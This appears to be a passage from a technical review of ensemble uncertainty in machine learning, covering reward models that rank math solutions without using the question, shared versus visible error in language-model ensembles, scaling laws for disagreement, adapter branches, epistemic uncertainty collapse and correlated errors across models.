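A stable ranking can also be misleading if it does not depend on the user's question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by altering the input of reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. A language model wrote between 4 and 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers ranked them once with the full input and again after removing the question, removing half of each solution, or replacing the question with one from another problem. They compared the rankings using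 Spearman's correlation.

For every number of solutions, the ranking changed least when the question was missing. The correlation increased with the number of solutions.

The next table gives the average accuracy of best-of-n selection across four problem sets. In the second column, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model selected among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the third, an 8-billion-parameter reward model selected among eight solutions from a much weaker Llama model.

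| What the reward model read | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Full solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Another problem's question and full solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

With the Qwen solutions, selection without the question kept most of the gain, but this is a weak test because the whole gain was only 2.1 points. The Llama solutions are a better test. Selection raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 points without it, so about 70% of the gain did not require the question.

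Xu and colleagues conclude that rewards depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question. But the question still affected the rewards. When the reward models were given the wrong question, selecting from the Llama solutions was slightly worse than not selecting. Changing only the numbers in a question also altered the rewards considerably, especially in school arithmetic. A solution usually repeats the numbers and the goal of its problem, so a reward model can often infer the question from the solution. If every solution misreads the question in the same way, the reward model cannot do this, and a coherent solution to the wrong problem may rank first.

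The experiment altered the input of one reward model at a time and did not compare several. If the members of an ensemble all score responses mainly by coherence, they may agree on a ranking that would be the same without the question. Ranking the responses again without the question is an easy way to check for this, and ranking them with a different question tests whether a model uses the question at all.

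## Errors that all the samples share, and the effect of model size

Ensemble members can all agree and still be wrong when their errors have a common cause. Reward models, for example, may make the same mistakes if they all favour coherent text. The cause can also be false statements in the training data, the limits of a shared architecture, or a training procedure that pushes every member towards the same oversimplified answer, and adding members of the same kind doesn't correct these errors.

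Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain the problem using the classical decomposition of a model's expected loss into data noise, bias and variance. The variance measures how far individually trained models scatter around their average, and the bias measures how far that average is from the truth. Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal only the variance, and not all of it, because the members of a deep ensemble normally share one dataset, so their scatter does not include the differences that another dataset would have produced.

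In their example, an ensemble is trained to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, prevents the networks from following the oscillations. The networks make similar errors, so they disagree little. Their errors are also counted as noise, so the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is far too high. Someone who trusted these estimates would conclude that more data could not help, although the networks have the most to learn in this region.

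### Visible and shared error

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of a language model's error appears as disagreement. They start from the irreducible loss, E, which is the loss that even a perfect model would have because text often has several plausible continuations. A member's reducible loss is whatever it loses beyond E. They then pool the members by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives an exact identity:

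average member loss − E = (average member loss − pool loss) + (pool loss − E)

The first term on the right, called the visible loss, is the loss that pooling removes. It is zero when the members make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. The second term is the loss that remains after pooling. It includes every shared error and cannot be detected from disagreement alone.

The following cases have two members and two candidates, A and B. Only one candidate is correct, so E is zero. Losses are in nats.

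| Members' probabilities of A | Correct answer | Average member loss | Pool loss | Loss removed by pooling | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.10 | A | 1.956 | 1.946 | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | B | 0.164 | 0.154 | 0.010 | 6% |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | A | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 42% |

In the first row, both members rank the wrong answer first, and pooling removes almost none of their loss. The second row has the same predictions, but B is correct. Pooling removes the same amount of loss in both rows because, with this way of pooling, that amount equals the average KL divergence from the pool to the members, which depends only on the predictions. Disagreement between the members therefore can't show whether the answer they both rank first is correct.

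The whole reducible loss can be called epistemic only if the models are well calibrated, because miscalibration also adds to it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested calibration by fitting a simple correction to the probabilities of 45 public models, which lowered their loss by less than 0.34%. The models could still have calibration errors that this correction could not fix.

### How disagreement changes with size

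The study compares 72 ensembles of public models. The cleanest comparisons use models that differ only in their random seed, from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families. Other ensembles pair models trained with different recipes, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the largest pairs two versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. The researchers also trained their own models, which predict text one byte at a time and have up to 170 million parameters. They tested the public models on web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen the text in training.

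Disagreement, measured as the loss that pooling removes, follows a power law in the number of parameters, N:

disagreement ∝ N^(−γ)

Disagreement declines slowly with model size, with an exponent γ between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the family. For Pythia, where γ is 0.138, a model with ten times as many parameters has 27% less disagreement, and halving the disagreement takes about 150 times as many parameters.

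The shared part falls faster than the disagreement. In separate fits for six families, its exponent ranged from 0.17 to 0.33 and was higher than the disagreement's in every family. The table gives measured values for the smallest and largest seed ensembles in three of these families. Losses are in nats per byte of text, and the researchers scaled up the disagreement to estimate its value in a very large ensemble.

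| Family | Parameters | Reducible loss of a member | Disagreement | Disagreement as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.581 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 0.254 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (trained on C4) | 7 million | 0.730 | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (trained on C4) | 1.28 billion | 0.176 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

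Between the two Pythia sizes, disagreement fell by 37% but the reducible loss fell by 56%, so disagreement made up a larger share of the reducible loss at the larger size. That share is still low even for the largest Delphi models, where about 86% of the reducible loss would remain however many seeds were pooled. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters puts disagreement at 13% to 33% of the reducible loss, so models of that size would still have most of their error in common.

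Hard tokens help to explain why disagreement declines slowly as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues grouped text positions by the entropy that a separate model gave them. Disagreement fell more slowly with size at high-entropy positions, so these account for a growing share of it. Once the byte-level models had trained on 25 bytes per parameter, further training hardly changed their disagreement, and context beyond about the first 16 tokens made little difference. On specialised text, such as chess games, folk tunes and formal proofs, disagreement could be several times higher than on ordinary web text.

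Training a larger model usually reduces the total error more than ensembling smaller ones. Most ensembles in the study had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of parameters, though the gap generally narrowed with size. According to the fitted laws, two Pythia models would start to beat one model of twice the size only when each member had somewhere between about 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters.

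### Sensitivity to the irreducible loss

The growing share depends on E, the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E by fitting it to the losses of models of different sizes, assuming that the shared error follows a power law. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss any tested model achieved on this text, since E cannot exceed a loss that a model has already reached.

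The table above uses the top of the range for E. At the bottom of the range, Pythia's share would rise only from 7.2% to 9.1%. If E were zero, the share would be about 5.1% at both sizes. In the fits for the public families, the share falls with size only if E is below a threshold of 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. These thresholds are all below the accepted range, but that range depends on the assumed power law. A power law for the total reducible loss fits the data about as well as one for the shared part alone.

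The decline in disagreement does not depend on E. To check the share separately, the researchers replaced the unknown true distribution with the predictions of a stronger model, such as the 30-billion-parameter MPT-30B for Pythia. The share again rose overall with model size in all five model families they tested, though its value depended on which stronger model they used.

### Finding the contexts where a model errs

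A small average share can still be useful if disagreement is concentrated where the error is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the same stronger models to estimate the members' reducible loss at individual positions in a text, then tested how well the members' disagreement and the entropy of one member each predicted that loss. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in reducible loss that each predictor explained, for the largest models tested in each public family.

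| Family | Disagreement | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 |

Disagreement was a better score than entropy in all four families, and its advantage appeared at the larger sizes. For the byte-level models, entropy was better at every size.

The comparison does not show that disagreement improves on the entropy of the pooled prediction, which was the stronger alternative in the classification tests. It also misses any error that the stronger model shares with the members. Shared errors are a particular concern for Delphi and Qwen, where the stronger model came from the same family as the members.

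### Members that share part of their training

An engineer can save compute by training one model part of the way and then continuing it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models, which they branched at four points between 0.5% and 62.5% of the way through training. Compared with fully independent models, the branches lost a share of their disagreement that approximately followed

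share lost ≈ 0.857 × (fraction of training in common)^0.445

Branching halfway through training therefore loses about 63% of the disagreement and saves only a quarter of the compute for a pair. Even branching after an eighth of the training loses about a third. The formula must fail for branches at the end of training, because the two models would then be identical and it would still predict 14% of the disagreement. It is also based on one original model and one independent comparison at each size.

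Low-rank adapters lose more of the disagreement between independent models than fully trained branches do. From the checkpoint at 62.5%, the researchers either continued to train all the weights or froze them and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining data. Pairs of fully trained branches kept 25% to 38% of the disagreement, whereas pairs of adapters kept only 9% to 18%, a further two- to fourfold reduction. Raising the adapters' rank to half the width of the network did not close the gap. The optimizer settings also differed, so the restriction to low-rank changes may not explain the whole gap.

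Agreement among adapters is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained models. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the uncertainty from Laplace-LoRA on the language model Phi-2 stayed flat however much fine-tuning data the adapter received. The paper suggests that there was too little fine-tuning data to matter compared with the huge amount of text used in pretraining.

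Training ensemble members to disagree does not restore useful diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one branch for disagreeing with the other, which raised disagreement 2.3- to 2.7-fold. But the members' average loss also rose, by 93% to 106% of the added disagreement, so the pooled prediction barely improved and sometimes got worse. The reward mostly created new errors in one member instead of exposing the errors both shared. This is a reason for caution about any ensemble that needs a diversity penalty to keep its members different, such as the adapters in the circle-packing search.

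### Epistemic uncertainty collapse

Larger networks can disagree less, contrary to what theory suggests, as happened with the medical-image classifiers. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten simple networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they had expected it to be highest. There, it was worse than chance at recognising images from another dataset.

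Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation that starts with a simpler case. Suppose half of all networks give Edinburgh a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information among many such networks is about 0.37 nats. Now put the networks into random groups of 100 and treat each group's average as one member. The averages are all close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the mutual information among the groups is only about 0.003 nats. The networks are as divided as before, but the averaging hides it. In general,

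total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, the term for disagreement between them approaches zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. The ranking can still differ between groups. In this example, about half of the groups would still rank Edinburgh first, since each average is just above or just below 0.5. If five in eight networks preferred Edinburgh, the averages would be close to 0.6 and fewer than one group in a hundred would rank Glasgow first.

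Kirsch then suggests that a wide network may act as an implicit ensemble. Its layers add up signals from many units, much as an ensemble averages its members, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. A related mathematical result shows that, under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, so their disagreement disappears. Kirsch calls the link between this result and the hypothesis speculative.

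The experiments confirm the collapse for explicit groups. Disagreement between groups of small networks trained on four points of a sine curve fell as the groups grew to as many as 64 networks, even far from the data. Groups of decision trees behaved the same way. Kirsch also divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of 1 to 12. Larger groups had lower mutual information on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, and were slightly worse at recognising them as unfamiliar.

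Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, using wider networks in each successive ensemble, and tested whether mutual information could distinguish the digits from pictures of clothing. The gap between the two is the difference in their average mutual information.

| Width | Gap in mutual information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 |

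The gap nearly halved, but the AUROC rose slightly. A fixed threshold chosen for small networks would miss more unfamiliar images when applied to large ones, while a threshold reset for each size would work about as well as before.

### Recovering disagreement from one network

If a wide network contains an implicit ensemble, it should be possible to extract the ensemble's members. Kirsch tested this on one MNIST network with 64 times the basic width by learning ten masks, each of which removes some of the network's units. The training favoured masks that differed from one another but still classified the training images well. The ten smaller networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But their average was worse than the original network at distinguishing clothing images from digits by entropy.

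Kirsch also removed the final averaging step from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, so that each region of an image produced its own class scores, and treated the regions as ensemble members. For the ResNet models, refusing to classify the images whose regions disagreed most generally gave better accuracy than refusing those with the highest entropy under the original model. However, calibration was worse, and the advantage largely disappeared after temperature scaling.

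These results are consistent with implicit ensembles but, as Kirsch acknowledges, do not prove that implicit ensembles cause the collapse. The training rewarded differences between the masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement it appeared to recover. Predictions from different regions of an image may also differ because only some of the regions show the object.

The collapse does not occur in every case either. Rosso and colleagues found that measured epistemic uncertainty fell with model size in vision transformers, but in ResNets it rose under one sampling method and stayed roughly flat under dropout. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such results describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, so they do not show how the total changes.

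Unlike the collapse experiments, the language-model results include a comparison of disagreement with error. A fall in disagreement is harmless if the members' errors fall at least as fast, as they appear to in the language models, but dangerous if the errors stay the same. Accuracy on MNIST hardly changed as the networks widened, so disagreement there may have become a smaller share of the error, though Kirsch did not measure that share.

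### What size does to rankings

All these studies measure probabilities, and none of their laws gives the rate at which the top candidate changes. That rate depends on the mean margin between the top two candidates as well as on its spread across members. Suppose there are only two candidates and the margin is the difference between their log-probabilities. If its standard deviation σ is small, the loss that pooling removes in a large ensemble is approximately

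½ p(1 − p)σ²

where p is the pool's probability for its first choice. Disagreement can therefore fall because the members' margins become more alike or because the members become more confident. The next table shows a small model and three possible larger models, all with about 37% less disagreement than the small one, which is the fall measured in Pythia. The last column assumes Gaussian margins.

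| Model | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Disagreement (nats) | Members that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Larger, same mean margin | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.019 | 11% |
| Larger, wider mean margin | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.1% |
| Larger, narrower mean margin | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.019 | 30% |

Disagreement can fall by the same amount whether rankings almost never change or change twice as often as before. In the seed comparison by Fehlauer and colleagues, the smaller models never converged again late in training, but that result also concerns probabilities rather than rankings. *PolyPythias* (2025) measures ranking changes more directly by comparing the multiple-choice answers of Pythia models trained with different seeds. It uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all answers match.

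Disagreement between chosen answers, like disagreement between probabilities, has to be compared with error. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves that the benefit of combining classifiers depends on the ratio of their disagreement rate to their error rate. Suppose two small models are each wrong on 30% of questions and disagree on 15%, while two large models are each wrong on 10% and disagree on 8%. The large models disagree about half as often, but their ratio is 0.8 rather than 0.5, so their disagreement can expose a larger share of their errors.

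Evidence from different developers' models is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, so adding another company's model only partly addresses the problem of shared errors.

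These findings do not contradict the growing share of visible error. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged over all positions in a text and mostly compared models from the same family. But a user who sees only the top-ranked answers could find that better models make fewer mistakes and that a larger share of the remaining mistakes are unanimous. An evaluator can check for this by reporting, at each model size, the share of wrong answers on which every member agrees.
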